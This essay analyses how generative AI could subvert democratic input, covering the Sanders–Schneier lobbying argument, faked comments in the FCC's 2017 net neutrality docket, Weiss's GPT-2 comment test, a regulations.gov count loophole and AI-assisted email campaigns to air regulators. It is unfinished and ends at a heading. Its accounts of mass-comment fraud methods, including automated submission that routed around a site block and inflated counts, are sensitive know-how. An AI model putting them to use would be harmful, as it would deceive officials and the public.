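# Generative AI and the Subversion of Democratic Processes: Text, Strategy and Speed

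## The 2023 argument: text, targeting and speed

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound on request. It became widely debated in politics after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers written prompts in fluent prose. In *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy*, published in the New York Times on 15 January 2023, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argued that such tools threatened democracy more through lobbying than through elections. Lobbying is the work of persuading officials to make, change or drop a law or rule. Sanders is a data scientist who works on public participation in policymaking, and Schneier is a security technologist who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School.

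The 2023 essay predicted that AI systems would write political text without practical limit, identify which officials to target with it, and do both faster and in more places than people can. Nobody had built the whole system it described, and the essay relied on examples and reasoning rather than measurements.

### How views reach officials

Schneier's framing of the subject reflects his background in computer security. In *How AI is changing democracy* (2026), an interview on the podcast Democracy Works, he described democracy as an information system that turns individual preferences into a group decision. On that view, an attacker can interfere wherever preferences enter the system or officials add them up. Voting is one such place, and there are many others between elections, most of which take written input.

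The most formal one in the United States is the public comment, a written view that a government body must or may invite before it adopts a rule. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describes the process in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). An agency gives notice of a proposed rule, lets the public submit "data, views, or arguments", and keeps the submissions in an online docket. It must then consider the relevant material, and if someone challenges the rule in court, it has to show that it answered any comment that raised a significant issue. Because this duty depends on the issue raised, a single letter that exposes an error in a cost estimate can force a reply. ACUS took no position on how much weight, if any, an agency should give to the number of comments on each side.

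Legislators have no comparable duty when they receive letters, emails and calls. They pay attention because they want to know what their constituents care about, and a person who bothers to write presumably cares more than one who does not. Lobbyists are paid to influence the same officials. They know which committee member is undecided and whose opinion that member respects, and they can often get a meeting.

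Two older practices exploit these channels. In astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, an organiser makes paid or coordinated advocacy look like the spontaneous views of ordinary people. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to change what a public believes or does. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) noted that researchers and social media companies had documented hundreds of influence operations, both foreign and domestic. The two practices overlap considerably, but astroturfing typically misleads officials about what the public thinks, while influence operations more often target the public directly.

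A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on a very large body of text to write and answer in ordinary language. By itself, it responds to a prompt and stops. An AI agent is an LLM set up to pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account and acting on the results. An LLM can write a letter against a bill, while an agent with the goal of defeating the bill could look up the committee, write differently to each member, and try another argument when nobody replies. The ChatGPT of January 2023 was an LLM behind a chat window, but much of what Sanders and Schneier imagined would need something closer to an agent.

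### The argument step by step

The essay starts with text. Sanders and Schneier wrote that ChatGPT could compose regulatory comments and letters to the editor, and could respond to news articles and social media posts millions of times a day. They said it could imitate the work of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that tried to influence the 2016 US election, without the agency's reported hundreds of employees and multimillion-dollar budget.

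They acknowledged that machine-written submissions were not new. They cited the million or more automatically drafted comments believed to have reached the Federal Communications Commission in 2017 during its dispute over net neutrality (whether internet providers must treat all traffic alike), and a Harvard undergraduate's 2019 test with 1,001 generated comments. They considered such mass submissions a crude tactic that relied on volume, and thought defenders had made some progress against it, noting that Facebook was removing more than a billion fake accounts a year.

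They worried more about a system that could choose whom to target. Using a model of the political network around a policy, such as corporate taxation or military spending, it would find the member of Congress with the most leverage over that policy. It would concentrate on undecided members of the relevant committee, then shift to the majority party as the bill approached a vote of the whole chamber. It might also pick out members who have influence with the leadership but such a low public profile that few others compete for their attention. It could then identify the interest group or political fund that most affects a given member's positions, estimate how large a donation would sway that group, or aim online advertisements at the group's supporters.

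The essay says little about how software would do any of this. Sanders and Schneier gave more detail two months later in *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, where they applied the idea to microlegislation, meaning small, hard-to-notice changes to a bill that benefit a particular interest. They proposed treating politics as a graph, with legislators, lobbyists and agencies as points and the relations between them as lines. Messages and campaign contributions travel along the lines. A machine-learning model trained on past cases would estimate how a contribution or message in one place changes behaviour elsewhere, including the probability that a donation of a given size will flip a vote on an amendment.

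Open societies publish much of what such a model would learn from, including votes, draft bills, contributions and lobbying disclosures. But lobbying happens largely behind closed doors, according to the same article, and a public record of how a member voted may reveal little about the conversation that settled the matter. A model could therefore be trained on detailed data about outcomes that contains little about their causes.

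The 2023 argument was that "it's the combination that's important", because text and targeting each have limited value alone. Thousands of well-written letters achieve very little if they go to members who have already made up their minds, and identifying the one undecided member is of little use without something persuasive to send. Lobbying firms already combine the two, but they rely on people whose judgement took decades to form. Such people are scarce and expensive, so clients use them on only a few matters at a time. If software could do both the writing and the targeting cheaply, clients could lobby on minor provisions that would never have justified a lobbyist's fee.

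Sanders and Schneier argued that speed would make an AI lobbyist more dangerous than the existing lobbying firms on Washington's K Street. Public opinion and press coverage can harden soon after an event, so whoever argues first has an advantage, as does whoever adjusts fastest when events change. (Later writing on AI swarms, groups of AI-run personas that coordinate and adapt, extends this reasoning to social media.) Software could also work in many jurisdictions at once, whereas human firms tend to stay within one state because law, procedure and political structure differ so much between states. An AI-assisted firm might try to place a provision in every bill moving through Congress, or in the bills of all fifty state legislatures.

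A follow-up essay, *We Don't Need to Reinvent Our Democracy to Save It from AI*, calls these strategies "AI hacking". A hack in this sense follows a system's rules but defeats their purpose. The essay warns that AI systems might find and carry out such hacks before human decision-makers can respond.

### What the authors conceded

Sanders and Schneier cautioned that the best strategy still needs money and insiders who can walk the halls of a legislature. A chatbot can suggest who should receive a campaign contribution, but for the foreseeable future a person has to pay it. They also saw a possible benefit, because few people can afford an experienced lobbyist and a cheap AI system that gives strategic advice might give some influence to people who have none. On balance, they expected the largest institutions to use the tools most successfully and the already influential to gain the most.

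The essay's reservation about access comes near the end but deserves more emphasis. If AI makes letters and political maps easy to produce while meetings and donations stay as scarce as before, it mainly helps those who already have meetings and donations. A foreign government or a small pressure group with excellent software but no contacts would still be shut out of lobbying that depends on personal access. Public comments and constituent mail are different because they are designed to be open to everyone.

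The follow-up essay referred to "our still-hypothetical political-strategy AI". In March, The Washington Times (2023) reported that the authors had not yet observed lobbying firms using such tools.

### Where advocacy ends and subversion begins

A citizen who asks an LLM to turn her complaint about a bus route into a clear letter, reads it, and sends it under her own name has not subverted the democratic process. Sanders and Schneier hold this view firmly. They wrote in their follow-up that if a text conforms to the intent of a real person, it should not matter whether an AI or a human assistant helped to write it. Wealthy people have always hired writers for such help. *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, published in February 2026, contrasts that citizen with a lobbyist who uses AI to write many letters and passes them off as the opinions of separate individuals.

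They argue that the citizen's use of the technology equalises power while the lobbyist's concentrates it. This difference explains why the matter is important, but it is a poor test for any particular letter. A large oil company that drafts a comment with AI and files it under its own name deceives nobody, while a penniless activist who invents five hundred neighbours deceives the official who reads their letters. Deception is the workable test. An attempt counts as subversion when the sender uses a false identity, conceals or lies about who is behind the message, or invents support. Otherwise it is advocacy, however much of the wording came from a machine.

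ACUS's categories for federal dockets fit this line reasonably well. Mass comments arrive in large volumes, often because an organisation has given its supporters a text to send. Computer-generated comments have content produced by software. Falsely attributed comments carry the names of people who did not submit them. ACUS was careful not to suggest that mass comments are a problem, since it encourages wide participation. False attribution is deceptive by definition and can harm the people whose names are used. Computer-generated comments can fall on either side of the line, depending on whether a real person endorses the text.

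Some uses of AI are hard to classify as subversion or legitimate persuasion. A campaign group's website may let supporters approve an AI-written letter with one click, and some will approve it unread. The supporters and their names are real, but the official who receives the letter may infer more concern than they feel. AI-guided targeting is also hard to classify, because it can involve no deception. A registered lobbyist who asks software which senator to call is doing ordinary work with a better tool. "Hacking" in Sanders and Schneier's sense is therefore broader than subversion, and part of what they warned about is cheaper legal lobbying.

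In their 2023 essay *How AI Threatens Democracy*, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner described three kinds of damage to democracy. Representation suffers when officials misread what their constituents want, accountability suffers when voters cannot find out what officials have done, and trust suffers when people no longer know which messages to believe. Sanders and Schneier wrote almost entirely about representation, while influence operations bear more on accountability and trust.

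### Four links in a chain

Influencing an official or a voter takes four steps: someone must produce a text and deliver it, the recipient must notice it, and it must change the recipient's mind or decision. Goldstein and colleagues described a similar sequence for influence operations that use LLMs. A capable model must exist, the propagandist needs access to it and a way to distribute its output, and the content must affect its target. Capable models now run on a laptop, so anyone can meet the first two conditions, but a propagandist must still distribute the content and influence the target.

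A little arithmetic shows why this matters. The cost of changing one mind is roughly

(cost of writing + cost of delivery) ÷ (chance of being noticed × chance of persuading once noticed)

where both costs are per message. Suppose, with invented figures, that a message costs $1 to write and $1 to deliver, that one recipient in ten notices it, and that it persuades one in twenty of those. Each changed mind costs $400. Free text brings the figure down to $200, and there it stays, however good or cheap the model becomes at writing, unless one of the other three terms moves as well.

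Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, made an estimate along these lines for American voters. Following the political scientist John Zaller, they separated receiving a message from accepting it. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots persuaded about as well as actual campaign advertisements once people had been exposed to them. The researchers then simulated the cost of getting that exposure, and estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter with an LLM, against $100 by the usual campaign methods. That saving of between a quarter and a half is substantial, but much smaller than free text might suggest. They also judged the usual methods much easier to scale, because it is hard to get large numbers of voters to talk to a campaign's chatbot.

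The evidence for the last link has strengthened since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers two further survey experiments, with 19,145 people, in which seven newer models outperformed campaign advertisements. But survey experiments show participants the message directly, so they don't test whether it would reach people or get their attention elsewhere.

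How hard it is to get a message delivered and noticed depends on the target. Regulatory agencies accept comments free through a web form and must by law consider them. Agencies use software that groups identical comments, and investigators have often exposed influence operations by their copied text. An LLM that words every message differently weakens both defences. Emailing a legislator is also free, but nobody has to read the message closely. Voters are the hardest to reach, because a campaign has to buy or earn their attention. Easily produced text may even make attention scarcer, since every extra message competes with the others. Chatbots are a large exception, because people already choose to ask them political questions. Whoever controls a popular chatbot can therefore get delivery and attention with little extra effort.

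Taken this way, the essay yields three claims that evidence can bear out or contradict.

1. On text: LLMs can produce political messages that recipients cannot tell from those of real citizens, in numbers large enough to distort an official's picture of public opinion. It would count against this claim if officials reliably spotted such messages, or if their decisions turned on arguments and ignored volume.
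2. On strategy: AI can identify the people and moments that decide a policy outcome, as well as an experienced lobbyist or much more cheaply. Accurate predictions of votes would be partial evidence. A real bill or rule that changed because someone followed the software's advice would be much better.
3. On speed: acting sooner, or in many places at once, wins results that the same messages would not win at a human pace. This is the hardest of the three to test, because it calls for a comparison between fast and slow versions of one campaign.

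The argument depends most on its claim about strategy. If that claim is wrong, the remaining danger is a flood of faster, better-written messages, which Sanders and Schneier considered less serious.

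## Machine-written comments on US federal rules

Public comments on federal rules are free to submit, and agencies must consider them. This makes rulemaking the cheapest place to send political text in bulk, and people were already doing this long before ChatGPT.

The process, which lawyers call notice and comment, dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Since 2002, Congress has required agencies to accept comments online. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes how the courts have interpreted the act. In Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments". Because the duty is to answer arguments, an agency can write one paragraph in reply to ten thousand people who make the same point.

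Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to read and answer comments in federal jobs, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that nothing in the act requires agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Stuart Shapiro, a former official at the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), went further in Stat News' *Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative* (2026), saying that no administration would let the totals affect its final decision.

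Substantive comments seem to have some effect. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, and used LLMs to match them with the agencies' replies and the text of the final rules. They linked about 18% of the comments to a reply. Of the comments matched to a modified provision, 11% contained wording that went directly into the rule, and for newly added provisions the figure was 26%. These rates cover only comments already matched to a change, so they are not the odds for an ordinary comment, and an agency may have arrived at similar wording independently. Human checkers confirmed 80% of a small sample of the direct matches.

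### The net neutrality docket of 2017

The best-documented fraud on the comment process did not require modern AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules and received more than 22 million comments. In May 2021 Letitia James, the New York attorney general, published the findings of a long investigation. Arbel (2021), in the Associated Press article *New York Attorney General*, reported that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake.

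The fake comments came from both sides in similar numbers, according to the attorney general's figures, although earlier analyses of the text had attributed almost all of them to supporters of repeal. Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million opposing it. Investigators could not trace the source of another 1.6 million, which also defended the existing rules.

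The industry campaign relied on lead generators, firms that collect and sell people's contact details, to find people willing to have a comment filed in their names. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* traces one such job from Broadband for America through a political consultancy and a second company to a small advertising firm in California. The advertising firm claimed that its online advertisements had signed up more than 1.5 million people. In fact it had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from stolen data posted online in 2016, and most of the others from a previous FCC campaign. James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, though it said the organisers had ignored warning signs. Three other lead generators settled for $4.4 million.

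The industry spent an average of about 50 cents a comment, which paid for names; the wording was already almost free. Weiss illustrates this with a campaign of 1.3 million comments that the researcher Jeff Kao had analysed. The software behind it built each sentence from interchangeable phrases, so one comment might begin "I strongly" and the next "I'd like to". A sentence with eight places for a phrase and three choices for each has 3⁸ = 6,561 versions. Few readers would notice the pattern in a single comment, but anyone who sorted the whole docket could see the same phrases in the same positions.

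The fake comments probably did not decide the outcome. According to internal documents that James's office obtained, the industry campaign wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, which suggests that he had already made up his mind. Weiss cites estimates that only about 800,000 of the comments were likely to be unique and authentic, and that more than 99% of those opposed repeal. The commission would have kept the rules if it had followed the majority of authentic comments, but it voted three to two to repeal them.

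The FCC's written replies also appear to address only a small share of the comments. The FCC took the unusual step of citing individual comments, and an earlier study found about 1,200 matches between those comments and the FCC's responses. Spangher and colleagues found roughly nine times more matches in which the FCC had answered a comment without citing it. The total is still in the thousands, for a docket of more than 20 million comments.

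### Weiss's test in Idaho

Kao could expose the 2017 comments because their text contained telltale signs. Max Weiss, then a 21-year-old Harvard student, wanted to know what would happen if comments had no such signs. Harvard's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020) reports that he had been studying how advocacy groups try to influence policy and had seen how much they valued comment periods.

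For his test, he chose Idaho's application to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Idaho wanted to make some recipients report on work or community activity. This was a request for a waiver, not a rule, but the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) invites comments on waivers in much the same way. Those comments can matter in court. Courts had already blocked similar waivers in three other states, partly because officials had not dealt with objections that the changes would defeat Medicaid's purpose.

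Weiss used the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. He downloaded 18,896 comments on earlier waivers in 17 states, replaced the names of places and governors with Idaho's, and trained the model further on the result. The model then generated 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 that he judged most coherent and relevant. Most opposed the work requirement, as the training comments had. Some described invented experiences, including one written as if by a social worker with more than 35 years in Idaho.

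A short program then opened the comment form, pasted in a comment, submitted it, waited for a random interval and began again. It ran from 26 to 30 October 2019. After 897 submissions the website stopped accepting connections from Weiss's laptop, so the program sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt without further problems. The docket closed with 1,810 comments, 55.3% of them submitted by the program. Weiss estimated the cost at under $100.

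He also tested whether people could tell the comments apart. He recruited readers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and first showed them six easy examples, including three obvious machine failures. The 108 readers who got at least five right then judged 20 comments each, drawn from 50 written by the program and 50 submitted by other people. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. They mostly assumed a human author, recognising 67% of the human comments but only 31% of the machine's. They mistook some human comments for machine-written ones because of spelling mistakes or a leftover "[Insert Comment Here]" from a campaign template.

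On 4 November, the first working day after the comment period ended, Weiss told CMS what he had done and withdrew all 1,001 comments. He had ended each one with a short tag so that officials could check his list.

The test showed convincingly that a novice could take over a federal docket. The evidence on whether people can recognize machine-written comments is weaker, because the readers were not Medicaid officials, spent about 13 seconds on each comment and saw only short ones. Weiss had also discarded more than half of the machine output he read. The test could not show whether the comments would have affected the decision, because he withdrew them before CMS could rely on them.

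### Recognising AI text in 2025 and 2026

GPT-2 is primitive by current standards. Today's models write coherent comments without half of them having to be discarded, and they can copy a careless style as easily as a polished one. Readers have had several years to get used to chatbot prose, which may help them spot low-effort examples. An agency would be unwise to count on that, because Weiss's readers readily mistook much cruder text for human writing.

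Software gives a more definite answer, though not always a more useful one. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* describes a run of two recent FCC proceedings through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram classified 131 of the 144 comments (91%) as fully human and only two as fully AI-generated. These were technical proceedings that attracted mainly companies and trade groups, which file under their own names and have little reason to invent citizens. The institute acknowledged that a flood was more likely in a mass campaign, and that the detector can miss AI text or flag text that somebody merely edited with AI. (It also disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's LLM, had written up the results.)

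A long submission to the FCC from Embratel, a satellite company, appears to mix human and AI writing. The detector rated its opening sections on ownership and licensing as human-written, but gave several of the more routine later sections scores above 50% for AI. Lawyers probably wrote the parts that needed their expertise and used an LLM for some of the rest, which would not ordinarily be considered fraud.

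Detection errors also become serious at scale. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of human comments, a hypothetical but plausible rate, it would flag about 1,650 real people's comments in a docket with 165,000 human comments. An agency that discarded flagged comments might miss a significant argument and lose in court as a result. Even a perfect detector would identify only how the text was produced, but the deception lies in the false name or invented experience.

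It remains unclear how common AI-written comments are across the government. Bloomberg reported in June that energy projects and environmental rules had drawn large numbers of comments, often produced with automation and AI, and that some agencies were considering systems to screen them. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) excerpted the report. The concern extends to local bodies such as Southern California's air regulator, which received some 20,000 emails from one campaign.

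The total number of comments has grown. Marcum and Paine calculated that agencies published an average of 279,000 rulemaking comments a year on regulations.gov, the government's main comment website, between 2008 and 2015, and 1.52 million a year between 2016 and 2025. But much of the second period came before capable LLMs, and a few dockets that attract very large campaigns account for most of the comments.

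### The comment count on regulations.gov

In July 2026 two researchers found a way to fake public interest that required no text. Anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov could tick "yes" to indicate that it held comments by several people or organisations, then enter how many, up to 999,999. The website added that number to the total it displayed for the docket. This option was useful because an organisation might upload a petition with thousands of signatures, but the form did not check the answer.

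*No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026) describes a test on a Bureau of Land Management docket about wilderness planning. On the morning of 16 July, the docket showed 310 comments. The researchers submitted one comment and said its attachment represented 999,999 entities. By the next day, the docket showed more than a million comments.

They were interested because of a much more prominent docket. OMB had proposed rules for federal grants that would give political appointees more power over research funding, and the count stood at nearly 500,000 when comments closed on 13 July. Many news outlets, including the New York Times, reported about half a million comments. The American Institute of Physics gave the figure as 496,769 in its science policy news. Campaigners also cited the figure. Environmental Protection Network's *Nearly 500,000 Comments Submitted in Response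 to Trump Administration's Proposal* (2026) presented the volume as a sign of wide concern.

The researchers first guessed that the true total was close to the roughly 50,000 comments OMB had posted by then, which proved much too low. In October, Marcum and Haddad (2026) reported in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that the posted total was 164,654, about a third of the number on display. Some of the gap could be genuine petition signatures, since the website recorded only the number that a submitter typed. An analysis of the comments posted by mid-July, which AIP cites, found that around 95% opposed the proposal.

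The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the website, removed the question from the form on 4 September 2026. Six days later it changed the count's description to note that it includes unpublished submissions. It did not correct the old totals, so in October the wilderness docket still showed 1,037,743 comments received and 4,477 posted.

Marcum and Haddad also looked for signs that others had used the loophole before them. In a random sample of 300 proposed rules, the number of comments received was usually close to the number posted. One exception was a maintenance order for a model of Airbus aircraft, with 656,575 comments received and four posted. They could not prove that anyone had inflated the first number, but could think of no other explanation. Large gaps elsewhere can be innocent, because the Environmental Protection Agency often posts one letter to represent thousands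 of identical ones.

A reader who had audited bulk submissions from 2005 to 2020 replied to the July post, objecting to simply removing the box. He had found inflated numbers only from groups that were not legitimate organisations, since established ones do not want an agency to catch them lying. He argued that if established organisations could not upload their supporters' comments together, they would send a million people to the website instead, leaving officials with a worse mess to sort. He preferred to let organisations that identify themselves, for example with a tax number, keep submitting in bulk.

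### What AI adds to cruder fraud

Until September 2026, a person could make a docket look busy by typing a number into a box. In 2017, stolen names cost about 50 cents each. AI does little for someone who only wants volume, and volume has no legal weight. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* similarly argues that the alarm over fake comments is overwrought because it rests on a misunderstanding of what notice and comment is for. This is persuasive as an account of the law, but journalists, campaigners and politicians do use the totals, as the OMB docket showed, and an official can also use them to deflect criticism of a decision.

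AI matters more for the part of the process that the law does protect. The work that a docket creates for an agency is roughly

(distinct texts × time to read each) + (significant issues × time to answer each)

A campaign of identical letters adds almost nothing to the number of comments an agency must read or the number of issues it must answer, because software reduces the letters to one text that usually raises one issue. Weiss's comments were all different, so an agency would have had to read or sort them, but they repeated a handful of arguments that opponents had made in other states. A determined opponent of a rule would try to raise more issues. If an LLM could produce hundreds of separate, plausible technical objections, the agency would have to answer every significant one or risk losing in court. The opponent might gain months of delay even if none of the objections was right.

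The best evidence suggests that current models are mediocre at this when used without expert help, though their ability remains uncertain. Spangher and colleagues gave LLMs proposed rules and asked how the rules should change. Only 18% to 30% of the LLMs' feedback matched points that human commenters had raised. The models criticised proposals in broad terms and offered fewer citations, less technical detail and less personal experience than people did. For most models, the feedback was also closest to the government's position and furthest from that of labour unions. Instructing the models to answer as a particular kind of person did not remove this skew.

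An agency can deal with generic objections fairly quickly. A trade association that gave an LLM its own data and had engineers check the output would get much stronger comments. But it could file those openly as ordinary advocacy, and a sound argument about a cost estimate would be no less sound because an LLM wrote it.

Testimony is different because its value depends on whether it is true. Agencies ask for comments partly to learn facts they do not have, such as what happens to patients who miss a reporting deadline. Weiss's imaginary social worker offered that kind of evidence. A few dozen such invented accounts, each with its own convincing details, could mislead a conscientious official. They would barely change the number of comments, and software that looks for duplicates would not find them. This seems a more serious danger than a flood of comments, although there is no documented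 case of invented testimony changing a federal rule.

### How agencies and Congress have responded

Agencies have begun to use AI to read public comments, some of which AI may have written. Bloomberg reported in August that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) summarizes the report, including a warning from former officials that courts may overturn the resulting rules. The act requires reasoned decisions, and an agency may struggle to explain how an LLM reached its conclusions. Sorting comments by support and opposition is also awkward because it gives officials a tally that the law does not require.

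*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a use that fits the law better. Software would group comments by the issues they raise and produce a list of the objections that an agency has to answer. It would count form letters as a sign of public interest without treating them as separate evidence, and flag near-identical AI comments from a single source. But if officials only ever see the list, they may engage less with the public's reasoning. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation blog argues that the act treats writing as a proxy for thought, and that cheap machine reading and drafting undermine the proxy on both sides. (Legislators face a related problem with the effort signal, what they can infer about a citizen's concern from the trouble taken to write.)

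Weiss had recommended CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out, and a code sent to each commenter's email address or phone. He expected attackers to get around both, but thought these measures would slow an attack and leave a trail. A bill now before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), would similarly require agencies to verify, as far as possible, that a human submitted each comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments, and could post one sample with the number received. If the verification worked, it would stop a program like Weiss's, but not a person who pastes in AI text. A campaign in which every letter makes a different argument might escape the bill's definition of a mass comment. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to report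 within two years on how common computer-generated comments are.

The Administrative Conference of the United States had addressed many of these issues in a 2021 recommendation, which set out best practices and let each agency decide which to adopt. It suggested that agencies consider using software to identify duplicates, and that they let people whose names were misused request that the comments be removed or anonymized. In 2024 Fois, then the conference's chair, was still urging OMB to consider guidance on these practices. The recommendation predates ChatGPT, and AI text with varied wording weakens duplicate detection more than it weakens the other measures.

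According to Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026), the conference returned to the subject in April 2026, when it sought consultants for a study of how agencies receive, analyse and answer comments, including their use of AI. On 26 October it asked the public for comments on the same questions. The full membership is due to take up the study in December 2027 or June 2028.

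## The 20,000 emails to Southern California's air regulator

Federal agencies must answer the arguments in public comments but can ignore the totals. Many local boards include elected politicians, who have more reason to care how many voters are angry. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, and usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item. In 2025 it received more than 20,000 emails opposing two proposed rules on gas heaters. In June its board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

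The Los Angeles Times reported in February 2026 that CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", had generated the emails. (GovTech also ran the article, as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.) Legislators soon cited the case as evidence that AI could defeat a regulation. That conclusion conflates three questions: whether the named senders were real people who had agreed to write, whether AI wrote the text, and whether the emails changed the vote.

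### The rules and the campaign

The district's staff spent nearly two years on the proposals, Rules 1111 and 1121. Gas furnaces and water heaters emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. The rules set targets for electric heat pumps to rise to 30% of manufacturers' heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, an article for the news site Canary Media. Manufacturers would also have paid a fee of $50 to $500 on gas appliances. Households could still have bought gas heaters, probably at a higher price. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths and save $25 billion in health costs between 2027 and 2053.

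The Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas) and its allies opposed the rules and incorrectly called them a ban on gas appliances. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the email campaign. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include SoCalGas's parent company, Sempra. He did not answer the Los Angeles Times when it asked who paid for the campaign and how much it cost.

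Klink and Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, had already described their methods in a sponsored interview, Campaigns and Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. CiviClick contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database of advocates. Klink said the company knew which local people would respond and presented a technical rule as a question about family budgets. CiviClick also guaranteed him a certain result and met its targets early.

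Partway through, the district amended the rules, and its staff pointed out that the emails addressed the old version. Klink ordered a second round, which produced three times as many emails as the first. If the total of 20,000 covers both rounds, the campaign got about one email for every 25 people it contacted.

Little of this resembles the cheap, instant lobbying that Sanders and Schneier imagined. Clevinger called the work "grueling", said the fight had lasted six months, and praised Klink for raising enough money early. By their account, people also did most of the strategic thinking, such as noticing that the board's members answer to voters in four different counties.

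About 250 people joined the board's meeting on 6 June 2025, online or in person. After the vote, the board sent the rules back to a committee. In March 2026 the board still had no timetable for returning to them.

### Whether the senders had agreed to write

The district's staff became suspicious because several of the emails came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names. Another thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. These oddities do not prove forgery, because a platform may send many customers' letters from one address, and a real supporter may approve a clumsy template without reading it.

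The district's cybersecurity team therefore contacted 172 people whose names appeared on the emails. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

Three of the five people who replied had not agreed to write, but five replies are too few to show how many of the 172 names were false. The number could be anywhere from 3 (1.7%), if all 167 people who did not reply had agreed, to 170 (98.8%), if none had. Even treating the five replies as a random sample gives a usual 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for the share of false names.

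The people who replied were not a random sample. Someone who learns that her name was used has a strong reason to reply, while someone who did send the email may see no need, which would exaggerate the fraud. A genuine sender may also have forgotten clicking a button. On the other hand, an invented person cannot reply at all. The district said it had too few answers to reach a conclusion about the whole batch, which seems right.

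A larger survey by email would have been impractical. To estimate the share of false names to within five percentage points, the district would have needed about 385 replies. At the same response rate, it would have had to contact about 13,000 people to get them, and those who replied might still not be representative. CiviClick's own records, which an investigator with legal powers could demand, would be much better evidence if they show when each person approved a message and what text that person saw.

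Campaigners asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney, Nathan Hochman, to investigate possible fraud. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that state legislators joined the request to Bonta in March. No investigation or finding appears to have followed by the autumn.

### Similar campaigns elsewhere

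In North Carolina, the pipeline company Williams wanted to lay 24 miles of new pipe beside an existing gas line. The seven commissioners of Forsyth County received hundreds of nearly identical emails in favour, including one from an address that began with "sexdemon". E&E News' *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* reports that when two commissioners replied to such emails, the constituents said they had not sent them. The campaign seems to have done its sponsor more harm than good.

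CiviClick was behind those emails too, and Williams's explanation of them may help explain the California replies. Mike Atchie, who works in community relations for Williams, told the commissioners that "groups" had contacted them on the company's behalf, and that the people named had opted in by supporting energy infrastructure and reliable energy. Carolina Political Review's *A fossil fuel company attempted to fake a grassroots movement* (2025) reports that he would not confirm that each person had agreed to the particular message sent from their address. Someone who once ticked a box in favour of affordable energy could honestly deny knowing about a letter on a pipeline, while the company could honestly say she had consented. Although she is a real person who roughly holds the opinion attributed to her, the official who reads the letter is still deceived, because she never wrote or approved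 it.

The evidence of false attribution is stronger in the San Francisco Bay Area. A group organised by the Bay Area Council, a business association, used a platform called Speak4 to email the board of the regional air district, which was considering its own pollution rules. A watchdog group obtained 85 of these emails through a public records request. SF Chronicle reporters confirmed in *'This was forged'* that at least 10 of the 85 (12%) were sent without the consent of the people named, whereas the South Coast sample gives no useful minimum for the 20,000 emails there. One resident, Anthony Clewis, told the newspaper, "I never wrote the letter" (quoted in Sierra Club, 2026). Speak4 advertises its use of AI, but it is unclear whether AI wrote any of these emails.

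Ohio regulators have received comments against renewable energy from people who did not authorise them or do not seem to exist. The regulators had done little about these comments by August, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026). All four cases concern energy or air pollution, which may reflect who can afford these campaigns. It may also reflect who looks for them, since environmental groups and energy reporters uncovered much of the evidence.

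### Whether AI wrote the text

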